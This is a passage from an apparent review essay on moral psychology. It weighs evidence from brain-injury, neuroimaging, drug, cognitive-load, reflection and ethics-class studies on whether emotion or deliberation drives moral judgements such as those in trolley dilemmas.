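The wording of the questions is a further problem. Koenigs and colleagues asked participants what they would do ("Would you … in order to …?"). Someone might say they would smother the baby and still think it wrong. The injury may therefore have changed what patients were willing to do more than what they judged to be right.

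The patients still had some emotions. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Patients with this damage refuse unfair offers more often than other people, which Koenigs and colleagues attribute to poorly controlled anger. They therefore attribute one unusual result to too little emotion and another to too much. This may be correct, since guilt and anger are different emotions, but it would be more convincing if researchers measured both emotions in the same patients during both tasks.

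The damage affects more than emotion. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* (2018) reports that these patients judge acts mainly by their outcomes and tend to overlook what the person intended. According to *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, they also have trouble recognising emotions in faces and voices and working out what others are thinking. The patients may judge a situation differently because they understand it differently, and their weak emotional response may result from the same misunderstanding.

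Other researchers have found the same pattern. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists ten studies, including this one, in which patients with ventromedial damage, injuries to the front of the brain or frontotemporal dementia approved of more sacrifices. However, *Moral reasoning, moral decision‐making, and empathy in Korsakoff's syndrome* mentions studies of brain injury in which patients' decisions were normal but their justifications were less mature.

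### Patients who approve of fewer

Damage to the hippocampus, which people need for memory and imagining scenes, seems to have the opposite effect. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, gave the same scenarios to five men with this damage and 11 healthy men. On the 13 difficult scenarios, the patients approved of the sacrifice 34% of the time, compared with 65% for the healthy men. The patients' skin conductance was higher, and most said they had relied on an instinctive aversion to harming anyone.

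These men had higher skin conductance for every kind of scenario, including non-moral ones such as a choice about how to harvest turnips. Their answers to the non-moral scenarios were normal, so general arousal is not enough to explain their moral answers. They may therefore not simply be the opposite of Koenigs's patients, with too much emotion instead of too little. Most of these men also said that they had not pictured the difficult scenarios in any special detail, whereas the healthy men had pictured them vividly. Someone who can't picture the people who would survive may give less weight to saving them. The men's own explanation, that they followed their feelings, is open to the same doubts as anyone else's account of their reasons.

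The healthy groups in the two studies also gave very different answers. McCormick and colleagues put the approval rate of Koenigs's patients at 70.5%. Combined with an odds ratio of 4.7, that rate implies that Koenigs's healthy group approved about a third of the time. The patients therefore approved about twice as often as the healthy group, although Greene wrote in 2009 that they did so "approximately five times" as often. McCormick's healthy men, at 65%, approved nearly as often as Koenigs's patients. With groups this small, what counts as normal depends a good deal on who happens to be in the comparison group.

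### Psychopathy and low empathy

Psychopathy offers another test, because people with this condition have shallow emotions and little remorse without having had a brain injury. When they consider moral dilemmas, brain regions associated with emotion seem to be less active than in other people. If weak emotion is enough to make people approve of a sacrifice, people with psychopathy should approve more readily than others.

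Research on personality in the general population partly supports this. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (2013) linked approval of sacrifices to low concern for others. In the imaging study *Cold or calculating?* (2013), people who approved of counterintuitive sacrifices tended to score higher on psychoticism, a trait that involves low empathy and antisocial tendencies, and on a measure of how much people like effortful thinking. Of the two, only psychoticism was associated with weaker activity in the subgenual cingulate cortex, an area implicated in empathy and guilt.

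Two people may therefore both approve of pushing the man off the footbridge, one because she has thought carefully and overcome her horror, and the other because he never felt much. These findings are correlational, and psychoticism is not the same as clinical psychopathy. Still, they are a good reason not to infer how someone reached a verdict from the verdict alone.

### What an active brain region can show

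Psychologists link disapproval of the push to emotion in large part because of Greene's imaging studies. In 2001 his team found that personal dilemmas activated the medial prefrontal cortex, the posterior cingulate and a region towards the side and back of the brain more than impersonal dilemmas did. At the time, researchers associated these areas with emotion. Impersonal dilemmas produced more activity in areas associated with working memory.

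That study compared types of dilemma. In 2004 the team also compared people's answers to difficult personal dilemmas, such as whether to kill a crying baby to save a group of townspeople. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which the team linked to abstract reasoning and self-control, was more active when people approved of the harmful act than when they disapproved. Difficult dilemmas also activated the anterior cingulate more than easy ones, which the team took as a sign of conflict between emotion and reasoning.

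These interpretations rely on reverse inference: they conclude that a mental process took place because a brain region linked to it was active. This evidence is strong only if the region is seldom active for other reasons.

Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, argue that the brain regions in Greene's studies have too many functions for their activity to identify a particular mental process. Researchers now assign the supposedly emotional regions to the default mode network, which is often active when the mind wanders. One study that Quinlan and Cohen cite found that the network's activity depended on how much detail people were holding in mind, not on how emotional the experience was. People may picture pushing someone in more detail than flipping a switch. Activity in the anterior cingulate might reflect error checking instead of conflict.

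Quinlan and Cohen also object that supporters of the model explain away awkward results. In 2004, for example, activity in one of the "emotional" areas was associated with approving of sacrifices. Greene's team replied that the result challenged only an overly simple view in which such judgements involve no emotion. Quinlan and Cohen conclude that no result could refute the theory. This goes too far, because if Koenigs's patients had answered the 13 scenarios normally, that would have been hard to reconcile with the theory. But their complaint about the scans is fair, because scans alone cannot show that the people who disapproved did so out of emotion.

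Response times are also hard to interpret. Greene's 2001 study found that people took longer to approve of a harmful act than to condemn it. McGuire and colleagues overturned this finding by tracing it to several scenarios that gave no good reason for the harm. People condemned those acts quickly, which lowered the average time for disapproval. In the real dilemmas, response times did not differ.

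According to Greene, later data showed that people who often approved of sacrifices were quicker to approve than to disapprove, while people who seldom approved were quicker to disapprove. Response time may therefore depend on which answer comes more easily to the person, and a quick answer is not necessarily the emotional one.

### Drugs that affect serotonin

Drugs let researchers change brain chemistry in healthy people and compare the effects with those of a placebo. In 2010 Molly Crockett and colleagues reported that citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the action of serotonin in the brain, made people less likely to approve of directly harming one person to save others. Unlike brain scans, such experiments can show that the change in brain chemistry caused the change in people's judgements.

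This result came from hypothetical dilemmas about harming innocent people, in which there is often no agreed answer. *Normal Human Variation* makes this point in reply to two critics who worried that citalopram might have stopped Jasper Schuringa, a passenger on Flight 253, from tackling a terrorist. Nearly everyone thinks Schuringa did the right thing, so his situation was not a dilemma of that kind.

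Later research also measured how much people are willing to do to avoid causing harm, not just whether they approve of sacrifices. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, built on their earlier finding that most people are more averse to inflicting pain on others than on themselves. According to the review *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions*, a drug that enhanced serotonin increased people's aversion to harm in the 2015 study, while levodopa, which enhances dopamine, made them less altruistic. These effects may not extend to judgements about right and wrong.

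It is also unclear what serotonin changes. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* describes a hypothesis that serotonin makes people hold back when they expect something bad. People normally hesitate when an action might bring punishment, and a modest reduction in serotonin removes this hesitation. In Footbridge, refusing to push means doing nothing, so a drug that makes people hold back could produce more refusals even if they felt no worse about the push.

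Researchers could test this with a case in which a man will die unless the participant acts to save him. Citalopram should make people more willing to act if it increases concern about harm, but less willing if it mainly makes them hold back.

### How soon the brain responds

Electrodes on the scalp can time changes in brain activity to within thousandths of a second. Ortigue, Thompson and colleagues (2009) used them in *Spatio-Temporal Dynamics of Human Intention Understanding in Temporo-Parietal Cortex* to study how quickly the brain distinguishes the intentions behind hand movements. The brain usually responds less to something repeated, so a weaker response to a repeated intention suggests that the brain has registered it as the same. The response to repeated intentions was weaker from 60 milliseconds after the hand met an object, and again at around 330 milliseconds.

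These movements had no moral content, but the brain's response to them suggests that some processing of intention begins long before an observer could describe what they had seen. The brain might distinguish a shove from a helping hand just as quickly. But an early difference in brain activity could reflect the hand's speed or grip rather than the intention behind the movement.

Even if a brain response distinguished harmful acts from harmless ones, it would not be a moral judgement. A surgeon and a mugger both cut people, and to condemn only the mugger, an observer has to consider why each did it. The brain could also detect harm early without the person using that information to reach a verdict.

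Other recordings test for bodily feelings more directly. Cui and Nakano (2024), in *Interoceptive Brain Processing Influences Moral Decision Making*, measured how the brains of 27 people responded to their own heartbeats while they considered 36 dilemmas. The responses did not differ between personal and impersonal dilemmas, though one might expect a difference if the push stirs the body more than the switch does. But a person may be upset without any change in how the brain processes signals from the heart.

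### Appraisal, emotion and judgement

In all of these studies, people have to understand a situation before they can react to it. Psychologists call this evaluation an appraisal. It can be quick and unconscious, and it need not include a moral judgment.

In Greene's account of Footbridge, emotion comes between the appraisal and the judgement. Huebner, Dwyer and Hauser suggested instead in 2009 that an unconscious appraisal of cause and intention leads to both the judgement and the emotion. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* describes a stronger version of this view, in which emotion and conscious reasoning both come only after the judgement. Hauser had also worked on the study of Koenigs's patients, which concluded that emotion was necessary for some normal moral judgements, so the same evidence is apparently compatible with either view.

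There are three possible orders, and they make different predictions:

- If the appraisal causes an emotion and the emotion causes the judgement, weakening the emotion should change the judgement.
- If the appraisal causes the judgement and the judgement causes the emotion, weakening the emotion should leave the judgement alone. Changing the judgement should change the emotion.
- If the appraisal causes the two separately, changing either one should have no effect on the other.

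Koenigs and colleagues recognised that their patients should have judged normally if emotion only follows judgement. The patients' unusual answers therefore favour the view that emotion comes before judgement, provided that the injury weakened their emotions without changing how they appraised the situation. This is doubtful because the patients tended to overlook intentions. The drug studies have the same weakness, because a drug could change how much attention people pay to the victim as well as how they feel about him.

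Correlations between feelings and verdicts don't settle the matter either. Horne and Powell (2016), in *How Large Is the Role of Emotion in Judgments of Moral Dilemmas?*, found that dilemmas provoked strong emotions but that these were only weakly related to people's judgements. This counts against the view that the strength of an emotion largely determines the verdict. It also counts against alternatives in which one appraisal produces both the emotion and the judgement, since the two should then go together. One possible explanation is that dilemmas upset people whichever answer they give, because someone dies either way.

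In a better experiment, researchers would give people a drug or a placebo, then ask what the person in the story did, what he intended and what would happen next, as well as how they felt and whether the act was wrong. If the drug changed people's feelings and verdicts but not their understanding of the case, that would be good evidence that emotion contributes to the judgement. To test whether judgement also affects emotion, researchers could give people a moral argument that adds no new facts about the case. If the argument changed their verdict and their anger then faded, the original judgement had probably been helping to sustain the anger.

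## Experiments on whether stopping to think changes the judgement

The disgust experiments and the studies of brain injury examined how moral judgement changes with emotion. Researchers can instead vary how much people think. If people need deliberation to approve of pushing the man off the footbridge, they should approve less often when they have no chance to deliberate, and more often when they have plenty.

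The table gives four common methods and what the dual-process model predicts for each.

| Method | What participants have to do | Predicted approval of sacrifices |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | Answer before a short deadline | Lower |
| Memory load | Remember a pattern of dots or a string of characters while judging | Lower |
| Forced delay | Wait before answering | Higher |
| Instructions to reflect | Think carefully, or consider how they would justify their answer | Higher |

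The predictions are clearest for cases like Footbridge, where deliberation has to overcome a strong negative reaction. Haidt would expect smaller effects, because he thinks people left to themselves mostly use extra time to find support for the judgement they have already made.

### Deadlines and distractions

In a 2008 experiment, Greene's team had 82 people read dilemmas while digits scrolled across the screen below the text. Some had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) reports that this extra task did not change people's verdicts. People took 0.75 seconds longer on average to approve the sacrifice, but no longer to refuse it. According to Quinlan and Cohen, Greene's team had predicted slower approvals, fewer approvals or both, so slower approvals alone counted as a success. But if the distraction did not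 change the verdicts, the experiment is weak evidence about what produces them.

Later studies produced conflicting results. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* lists experiments in which time pressure lowered approval of sacrifices, raised it or made no difference. In others, the effect depended on details such as whether one death would save five people or 500.

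Rehren combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants, counting an effect as positive if it was in the direction the dual-process model predicts. The average effect was g = 0.06 (95% interval 0.00 to 0.12), which narrowly missed statistical significance. Even the top of that interval is well below 0.2, which psychologists conventionally call a small effect.

The true figure may be even lower, because small studies that contradicted the model seemed to be missing from the published literature. The kind of correction that Landy and Goodwin used for disgust lowered the estimate to -0.02. A second method gave -0.11, a reliable effect in the opposite direction from the model's prediction. The second method tends to overcorrect, so Rehren suggests reading its result as no effect.

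The studies that used only personal dilemmas, such as Footbridge, had an average effect of 0.03, which was not statistically significant either. This matters because defenders of the model could object that many of the studies used cases like Switch, where people have little emotion to overcome.

A better defence is that the methods are too weak. Someone can probably remember a pattern of dots and still notice that five is more than one. Rehren found that studies which had checked that their method worked did not differ reliably from the rest. However, the studies with successful checks had an average effect of 0.11, which was reliably above zero and gives the defence some support. The usual check was also poor, because it compared response times, and people who take longer to answer are not necessarily deliberating.

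Combining several methods should have a stronger effect than using one, but the average effect in studies that did so was -0.09. Rehren adds that if the methods don't work, the studies don't support the model. In that case, they aren't evidence against it either.

Effects were larger in studies that first made people tired or stressed, for example by depriving them of sleep, than in studies that used a memory load. The studies of tired or stressed people are harder to interpret, because exhausted people may feel differently about a killing as well as think less about it.

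### Answering the same dilemma twice

An average can stay the same while individuals change their minds in opposite directions. In 2019 Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tested for this by having each person judge the same dilemma twice. In one dilemma, water is rushing into a damaged submarine and will drown 12 people on the upper level. You can save them by hitting a switch that sends the water to the lower level, where it will drown your brother and three others.

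In the procedure De Neys (2020) describes in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, people first gave the answer that came to mind, under a strict deadline and while remembering a complex visual pattern. They then saw the dilemma again and took as long as they liked to give a final answer. If approval depends on deliberation, most people who approved in the end should have refused at first.

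Few people changed their minds between their first and final answers. According to the lecture slides *Conflicting Evidence against a Dual-Process Theory of Moral Judgement*, about 84% of the people who finally refused had also refused at first, and the figure for approvals was almost the same.

People might have repeated their first answer to look consistent. To check, Bago and De Neys had another group answer only once, with no deadline. In that group 85.4% of answers were approvals, compared with 84.5% of final answers in the main study, so answering quickly first does not seem to have affected people's final answers. These approval rates are far higher than is usual for Footbridge, which suggests that the dilemmas provoked little resistance. But in another of their studies few people approved, and few changed their minds either.

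Quick approvals are a problem for anyone who treats "intuitive" and "emotional" as the same thing. Someone may see at once that 12 deaths are worse than four, and judge that hitting the switch is right, without being aware of any steps in between. That judgement is a moral intuition, but it comes from comparing costs and benefits. If every intuition were an emotional reaction, quick approvals and quick refusals would both be emotional, so emotion could not distinguish them.

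This does not show that people who approve quickly feel nothing, since they presumably care about the 12. Greene can still hold that refusals depend more on an emotional reaction to the act, but he needs other evidence for that, such as the studies of patients with brain injuries.

*Intuitive and Counterintuitive Morality* describes an experiment with a drug that reduces the physical arousal involved in emotion. People who took the drug refused more sacrifices than those who didn't. If refusals came from a literal gut reaction, the drug should have reduced them.

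De Neys also warns against concluding that approving of a sacrifice is correct because it takes deliberation. People often approve without deliberating, and deliberation does not always improve an answer. In one study he cites, people had to say whether sums such as (32 − 8) ÷ 4 leave a remainder. Some did the calculation, and others guessed because all the numbers were even. On problems where this shortcut gave the right answer, people with lower scores on tests of cognitive capacity did better, because those with higher scores tended to do the calculation and sometimes made mistakes.

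### Separating concern for outcomes from aversion to harm

All these studies measure how often people approve of a sacrifice. Approval can reflect a strong concern for saving lives or a weak aversion to causing harm, as the research on low empathy suggested.

In 2013 Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski proposed a way to measure concern for outcomes and aversion to harm separately, called process dissociation. They added dilemmas in which the harm does more damage than it prevents, such as killing someone to stop a paint bomb from going off. These dilemmas are called congruent because both motives lead to refusal, while ordinary sacrificial dilemmas are called incongruent because the motives lead to different answers.

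The calculation assumes that concern for outcomes determines a person's answer with probability U (for "utilitarian", which here means the same as "consequentialist"). When it does not, aversion to harm determines the answer with probability D (for "deontological"). In a congruent dilemma, either one leads the person to reject the harm, so the probability of rejection is U + (1 − U) × D. In an incongruent dilemma, only aversion to harm does, so the probability is (1 − U) × D. Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves U, and dividing the second by (1 − U) gives D:

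U = P(reject harm, congruent) − P(reject harm, incongruent)

D = P(reject harm, incongruent) ÷ (1 − U)

Suppose someone rejects 90% of the harms in congruent dilemmas and 60% of those in incongruent ones. Then U = 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, and D = 0.60 ÷ 0.70 = 0.86. This person has a strong aversion to harm (D) and a weaker concern for outcomes (U).

Two people who give the same answers to ordinary dilemmas can have quite different scores. For example, Ann and Ben might both reject 40% of the harms in incongruent dilemmas. If Ann rejects 90% of the harms in congruent dilemmas, her U is 0.50 and her D is 0.80. If Ben rejects only 50%, his U is 0.10 and his D is 0.44. A standard study would treat them as equally "utilitarian", although Ben accepts harm mostly because he objects less to hurting people.

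Conway and Gawronski found that a memory load lowered U, as the dual-process model predicts, but their load experiment had only 56 participants. Rehren combined 12 studies of this kind, with 2,577 participants, and estimated the effect on U at 0.11. The interval ran from -0.01 to 0.23, so the real effect could be zero or modest.

### Consequences, norms and doing nothing

Process dissociation cannot distinguish aversion to harm from reluctance to act, because in nearly all these dilemmas a person refuses the sacrifice by doing nothing. Someone busy remembering dots may refuse because doing nothing seems easier or safer.

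Gawronski and colleagues developed the CNI model in 2017. It measures sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). Each of their dilemmas has four versions. In one set, participants imagine running a hospital when a student volunteering abroad has caught a contagious virus.

| Decision | Effect of the virus on others | Best for the greater good | Required by the norm |
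|---|---|---|---|
| Give her medicine that stops the virus spreading but will kill her | Kills children and old people | Act | Do not act |
| Give her the same medicine | Causes stomach cramps | Do not act | Do not act |
| Take her out of quarantine for treatment that will save her life, at the risk of spreading the virus | Causes stomach cramps | Act | Act |
| Take her out of quarantine for the same treatment | Kills children and old people | Do not act | Act |

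A person guided only by consequences would act in the first and third cases, and one guided only by norms would act in the last two. Someone who just prefers to do nothing would not act in any of the four. Researchers estimate C, N and I by finding the values that best fit people's answers across many such sets.

Gawronski and colleagues used the model in two memory-load studies, each with 194 people. The only reliable effect of the load was to strengthen people's preference for doing nothing, and they were as sensitive to consequences with it as without it. This suggests that people with less chance to deliberate in earlier studies may have approved of fewer sacrifices because they were more reluctant to act, rather than because they were less able to weigh lives.

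The inaction score is the least stable of the three. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, cite a study in which American online workers took the test twice, a month apart. Their two sets of scores correlated at 0.81 for consequences and 0.84 for norms, but only 0.41 for inaction. This instability matters more when researchers compare individuals than when they compare large groups. The model also has critics, including Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*. One difficulty is that a preference for inaction can be a moral view, since many people believe that killing is worse than letting die.

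In 2018 Gawronski and colleagues used the CNI model to study mood, and reported that people who had listened to happy music were less sensitive to moral norms than others, but no more sensitive to consequences and no more inclined to act. With ordinary dilemmas, the researchers would have seen only that happy people approved of more sacrifices, and might have concluded that happy people were weighing lives more carefully. Sadness and anger had no reliable effect, so the study is not evidence that emotions unrelated to a dilemma generally affect moral judgement.

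The load results conflict with the two-response studies. As *Conflicting Evidence against a Dual-Process Theory of Moral Judgement* points out, if a memory load makes people reluctant to act, Bago and De Neys's participants should have refused more often in their first answers, when they were under load. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (2025) reports that, in dilemmas that required action, people under a heavy load approved of more sacrifices than people under a light one. Since similar experiments have found fewer approvals, more approvals and no change, load probably has little general effect on verdicts. The differences may come from the particular stories or from chance.

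Asking people to reflect has not had the predicted effect on concern for consequences either. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, describes research in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms but not to consequences, and did not change their preference for action or inaction. The dual-process model would predict the opposite. One possible explanation is that "it's wrong to kill" is the easiest reason to put into words.

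### Puzzles and arguments

The best-known evidence that reflection changes moral judgement comes from Paxton, Ungar and Greene's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2012). In their first experiment, they tried to make people reflective with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but the tempting answer is 10 cents.

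People who did the puzzles first rated sacrifices 3.77 out of 7 for acceptability, compared with 3.25 for people who did the puzzles afterwards. In the group that did them first, those who solved more puzzles found the sacrifices more acceptable. The analysis included only 92 people.

*Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)* (Pereira, 2024) describes several attempts to repeat this result. Attie and Knobe tested about 300 people and found averages of 3.19 and 2.99, a difference that could be due to chance. A 2019 replication found an average of 3.54 for the group that did the puzzles first and 3.66 for the other group. Pereira's own study of 160 people found averages of 2.74 and 2.96. The puzzles made no reliable difference, and the group that did them first again scored slightly lower, the opposite of the original effect. Paxton's team repeated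 the result with a different dilemma, but with only 17 people.

The puzzles may not have made anyone reflect. In Pereira's study, 63% of participants were at least somewhat familiar with them, and a person who remembers the answer doesn't need to think. Gouiran and Cova (2024), in *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant*, suggest that the usual methods may fail to change how much people reflect.

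The evidence that habitually reflective people approve of more sacrifices is more consistent. But Gouiran and Cova report that this holds only when researchers ask whether the sacrifice is permissible. In two studies by Royzman and colleagues, scores on the puzzles correlated at 0.17 and 0.29 with judging the sacrifice permissible but optional, and at -0.03 and -0.13 with judging it required. Someone committed to the best overall outcome should think the sacrifice is at least the better choice, so these people do not seem to be arriving at consequentialism through reasoning.

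Gouiran and Cova propose that reflective people are more lenient in general. In two studies with 455 and 428 participants, reflective people were more tolerant of minor wrongs that involved no dilemma, and this tolerance helped explain the link between being reflective and approving of sacrifices.

In their second experiment, Paxton and colleagues gave people the story of Julie and Mark with either a strong or a weak argument that the incest was acceptable. Some people judged it immediately, and others first had two minutes to think about the argument. The strong argument made people more accepting than the weak one did, but only if they had the two minutes. This seemed to show that private reasoning could change a judgement about a taboo, which Haidt thinks is rare.

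Later research did not confirm this finding. A paper with the same main title, *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022), reports two much larger replications with Czech students. In the first, with 347 people, neither the strength of the argument nor the time to think made a difference. In the second, with 717, the stronger argument had a very small effect, which was no larger for people who had time to think. These results make it doubtful that two minutes' thought makes people more responsive to a good argument, at least when the argument is about incest.

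In *Reasons Probably Won't Change Your Mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) looked at a wider range of dilemmas. People made a decision, then read reasons for the option they had chosen, for the option they had rejected, or for both, and decided again. They changed their decision slightly more often after reading only opposing reasons than after reading only supporting ones. Most kept their original decision whatever they had read. They also rated the reasons on their own side as better.

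In dumbfounding studies outside the West, how much people's verdicts changed depended on the topic. McHugh and colleagues recorded verdicts before and after challenging them. In the Indian sample of 181, the number who judged the incest wrong fell only from 115 to 109. In the sample mainly from the Middle East and North Africa, 75 of 253 people initially condemned the man who broke his promise to visit his mother's grave, and 47 did so afterwards. These are net changes, so they don't count people whose switches in opposite directions cancelled out. But the larger drop in the second sample suggests that people reconsider when they don't feel strongly about the case.

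### Two explanations for an unchanged answer

When people give the same answer before and after thinking, the thinking may still have influenced the second answer, though sometimes it probably did not. For example, a landlord might reject a foreign applicant out of prejudice, spend two minutes finding a respectable excuse, and reject him again.

Suppose a nurse refuses at once when a neighbour asks for a patient's test results, and still refuses after two minutes' thought. Thinking didn't change her answer because it was already right. She learned long ago why patients need privacy, and she can now act on those reasons without going through them again.

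An experiment that records only whether people change their answers cannot distinguish the nurse from the landlord. Knowing that people rate the reasons on their own side more highly does not help much either, because the landlord would do so out of bias and the nurse would do so because her reasons really are better.

A more informative test is to change the reasons in the case and see whether people's quick answers change with them. Białek and De Neys did something like this in 2017. According to the lecture notes *Conflicting Evidence against a Dual-Process Theory of Moral Judgement*, time pressure and memory load did not appear to affect how much people considered an action's outcomes. If so, quick answers can reflect at least one kind of good reason. *Intuitive and Counterintuitive Morality* similarly argues that intuitive judgements are "nothing like crude gut reactions" and respond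 to a complex range of factors.

Quick answers are also influenced by things that are not good reasons, such as the order in which cases are presented, which affected even philosophers who had paused to reflect. A person who has absorbed a bad rule will apply it as fluently as the nurse applies a good one. Two minutes of reflection may be too little to undo years of learning, but someone who defends eating meat throughout an experiment might still give it up after a term of ethics classes.

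## Studies of how moral reactions change over time

People seem to have little direct control over their moral reactions, meaning the ability to produce or stop a response at will. Greene (2017) writes in *The rat-a-gorical imperative* that a person can override the horror of pushing the man off the footbridge but cannot make it disappear. People may still have indirect control, meaning the ability to shape later responses through practice, attention or circumstances. A runner, for example, can't lower her resting pulse at will but may lower it through months of training. To test whether moral reactions work this way, researchers have to change something and measure people's responses later.

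### Teaching the ethics of eating meat

There was little reason to expect ethics classes to change what students do. Schwitzgebel (2013) reviewed the evidence in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* and had only two laboratory studies of honesty and two studies of donations to student charities, which suggested no overall effect. Philosophy professors are much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is morally bad, yet they report eating it about as often.

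In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) tested the effects of ordinary philosophy teaching at the University of California, Riverside. Singer, a philosopher well known for advocating vegetarianism, and Cokelet expected students to buy less meat afterwards, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference.

The 1,332 students belonged to four large introductory classes, which met weekly in small discussion groups. About half the groups read a ten-page article arguing that the pleasure of eating meat does not justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals, then discussed it for 50 minutes. They could also watch an 11-minute video with footage from factory farms. The other groups read and discussed an article on giving to charity. Students could not have known in advance which topic their group would cover, but the assignment was only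 partly random because the teaching assistants picked their own topics. Everyone who taught the meat groups was a vegetarian.

In an anonymous questionnaire about a week later, 43% of students in the meat groups agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% in the charity groups. The researchers also obtained receipts for 13,642 campus food purchases by 495 of the students. They looked mainly at purchases of at least $4.99, which excluded many snacks and drinks. Meat purchases fell in the meat groups and stayed level in the charity groups.

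The psychologist Nina Strohminger told Scientific American that she wanted the effect to be real but could not rule out some unknown difference between the groups. She added that even if the effect was real, another nudge might undo it.

In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) then taught the meat material to 730 new students and showed the video to about half of them. Most of the teaching assistants this time were not vegetarians. The share of students who called eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37% at the start of term to 54% after the discussion. The researchers compared the students' purchases with those of 226 students from outside these classes.

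The table shows the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First study, meat ethics | 52% | 45% |
| First study, charity | 52% | 52% |
| Second study, meat ethics with video | 51% | 37% |
| Second study, meat ethics without video | 50% | 47% |
| Second study, comparison group | 52% | 53% |

The second study makes it less likely that the first result was a fluke, especially because the researchers had registered their main predictions and tests in advance. But they had receipts for only 113 of the students they taught, so the separate figures with and without the video are rough. The small drop without the video could easily be due to chance. When the researchers counted purchases of every size, meat fell from 30% to 25% in the group without the video, which was barely statistically significant.

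It is also unclear what changed the students' behaviour. After the first study, Schwitzgebel thought social influence was the most likely cause, followed by the emotional effect of the video and then argument, while his co-authors thought reason might have played a bigger role. In the second study, students who had not seen the video changed their opinions at least as much as those who had, and students whose teaching assistants were not vegetarian also bought less meat. So neither the video nor a vegetarian teacher seems essential.

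Classmates may still have influenced one another. At the end of each discussion, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Overall, 39% did, but the share ranged from 5% in one group to 79% in another, and one assistant saw a student stand up and announce that they would pledge. All this fits Haidt's model reasonably well, since he expects reasoning to change people's minds mainly when they hear it from others.

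Students' opinions poorly predicted what they bought. In the second study, meat made up 20% of later purchases among those who called eating it unethical and 26% among the rest. Hardly any students seem to have become vegetarian, and the drop came from many of them eating a little less meat. The receipts also don't show whether students felt differently about meat. A student who doesn't buy bacon may want it as much as ever, or she may have begun to find it unappealing, which would mean her reaction had changed.

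Some results were less encouraging. In the first study, the researchers also sent students a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant. Only a third of the students used it, and in each group, 10% of those who used it bought something without meat. The reading on charity may have backfired. Students who had read that they should give money away instead of spending it on luxuries were less inclined to cut back on luxuries than students who had read about meat.

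The receipts in these studies cover a few months at most after the teaching. The researchers had hoped to follow the second group for a year or more, but the COVID-19 pandemic prevented it. *Low-Cost Climate-Change Informational Intervention Reduces Meat Consumption Among Students for 3 Years* (2023) covers a longer period. It reports that students randomly assigned to a talk about meat's effects on the climate and on health cut their meat consumption by 5.6 percentage points, with no sign of a reversal over three years. According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, however, the same team's earlier analysis of a single academic year showed meat purchases returning to roughly their old level by the end. The later analysis uses more data and deserves more weight. But because the talk also covered health, students may have eaten less meat without changing their moral view of it.

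Mathur, Peacock and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat*, ran three randomised experiments with a 20-minute documentary and found that even very large changes in intention did not lead people to eat differently. Many studies of ethics teaching measure only what students say they believe or plan to do, so their findings may not extend to how students behave.

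### Reinterpreting what one feels

Cognitive reappraisal means deliberately reinterpreting a situation to change how one feels about it. A medical student who feels sick at the sight of an open wound might think of it as a repair job. If people can do this with moral reactions, they have some influence over a feeling even after it has begun.

In 2012 Matthew Feinberg and colleagues tested whether reappraisal affects moral judgement, using stories about disgusting acts. In their first two studies, people who reappraised more were less likely to condemn the acts intuitively. These results are correlational, and people who mind an act less may find it easier to reappraise. In the third study, the researchers therefore told some participants to reappraise their reactions to an upsetting film, while others only watched it. Those who had reappraised then reported weaker emotions about the stories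 and made fewer intuitive condemnations.

This experiment comes closer to testing Haidt's claim than the ones with bad smells, because it changed people's emotional response to the act itself. But it does not isolate the emotion, because someone who has just practised taking a detached view may think differently about whether a disgusting act does any harm, as well as feeling less disgust at it.

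Feinberg and colleagues obtained a similar result in 2014 with a real political question. They showed people a video of two men kissing and told some of them to reappraise their reactions. Conservatives who did so expressed more support for same-sex marriage afterwards than conservatives who weren't told to.

The evidence that reappraisal changes feelings in general is much broader. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers taught brief reappraisal techniques in a study of more than 21,000 people in 87 countries and regions. The techniques reduced negative emotions and increased positive ones. But participants reported their own feelings soon after learning what the technique was for, and some may have reported the improvement they thought the researchers wanted. Neither that study nor Feinberg's shows that someone who reappraises an act today will react to it more mildly next month.

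### Choosing whether to feel empathy

People can also influence their reactions by controlling what they pay attention to. The psychologist Jamil Zaki argued in 2014 that empathy, which people often regard as automatic, depends heavily on whether they want to feel it. Someone who expects a charity worker's story to be painful or expensive can cross the street before hearing it. Someone who wants to be close to a friend may try to imagine what the friend is going through.

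People often feel less compassion for many victims than for one, so compassion doesn't simply follow the amount of suffering. In a 2011 experiment by Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne, this happened when people expected to be asked for a donation, but not when they didn't. People probably held back their compassion when it threatened to cost them money.

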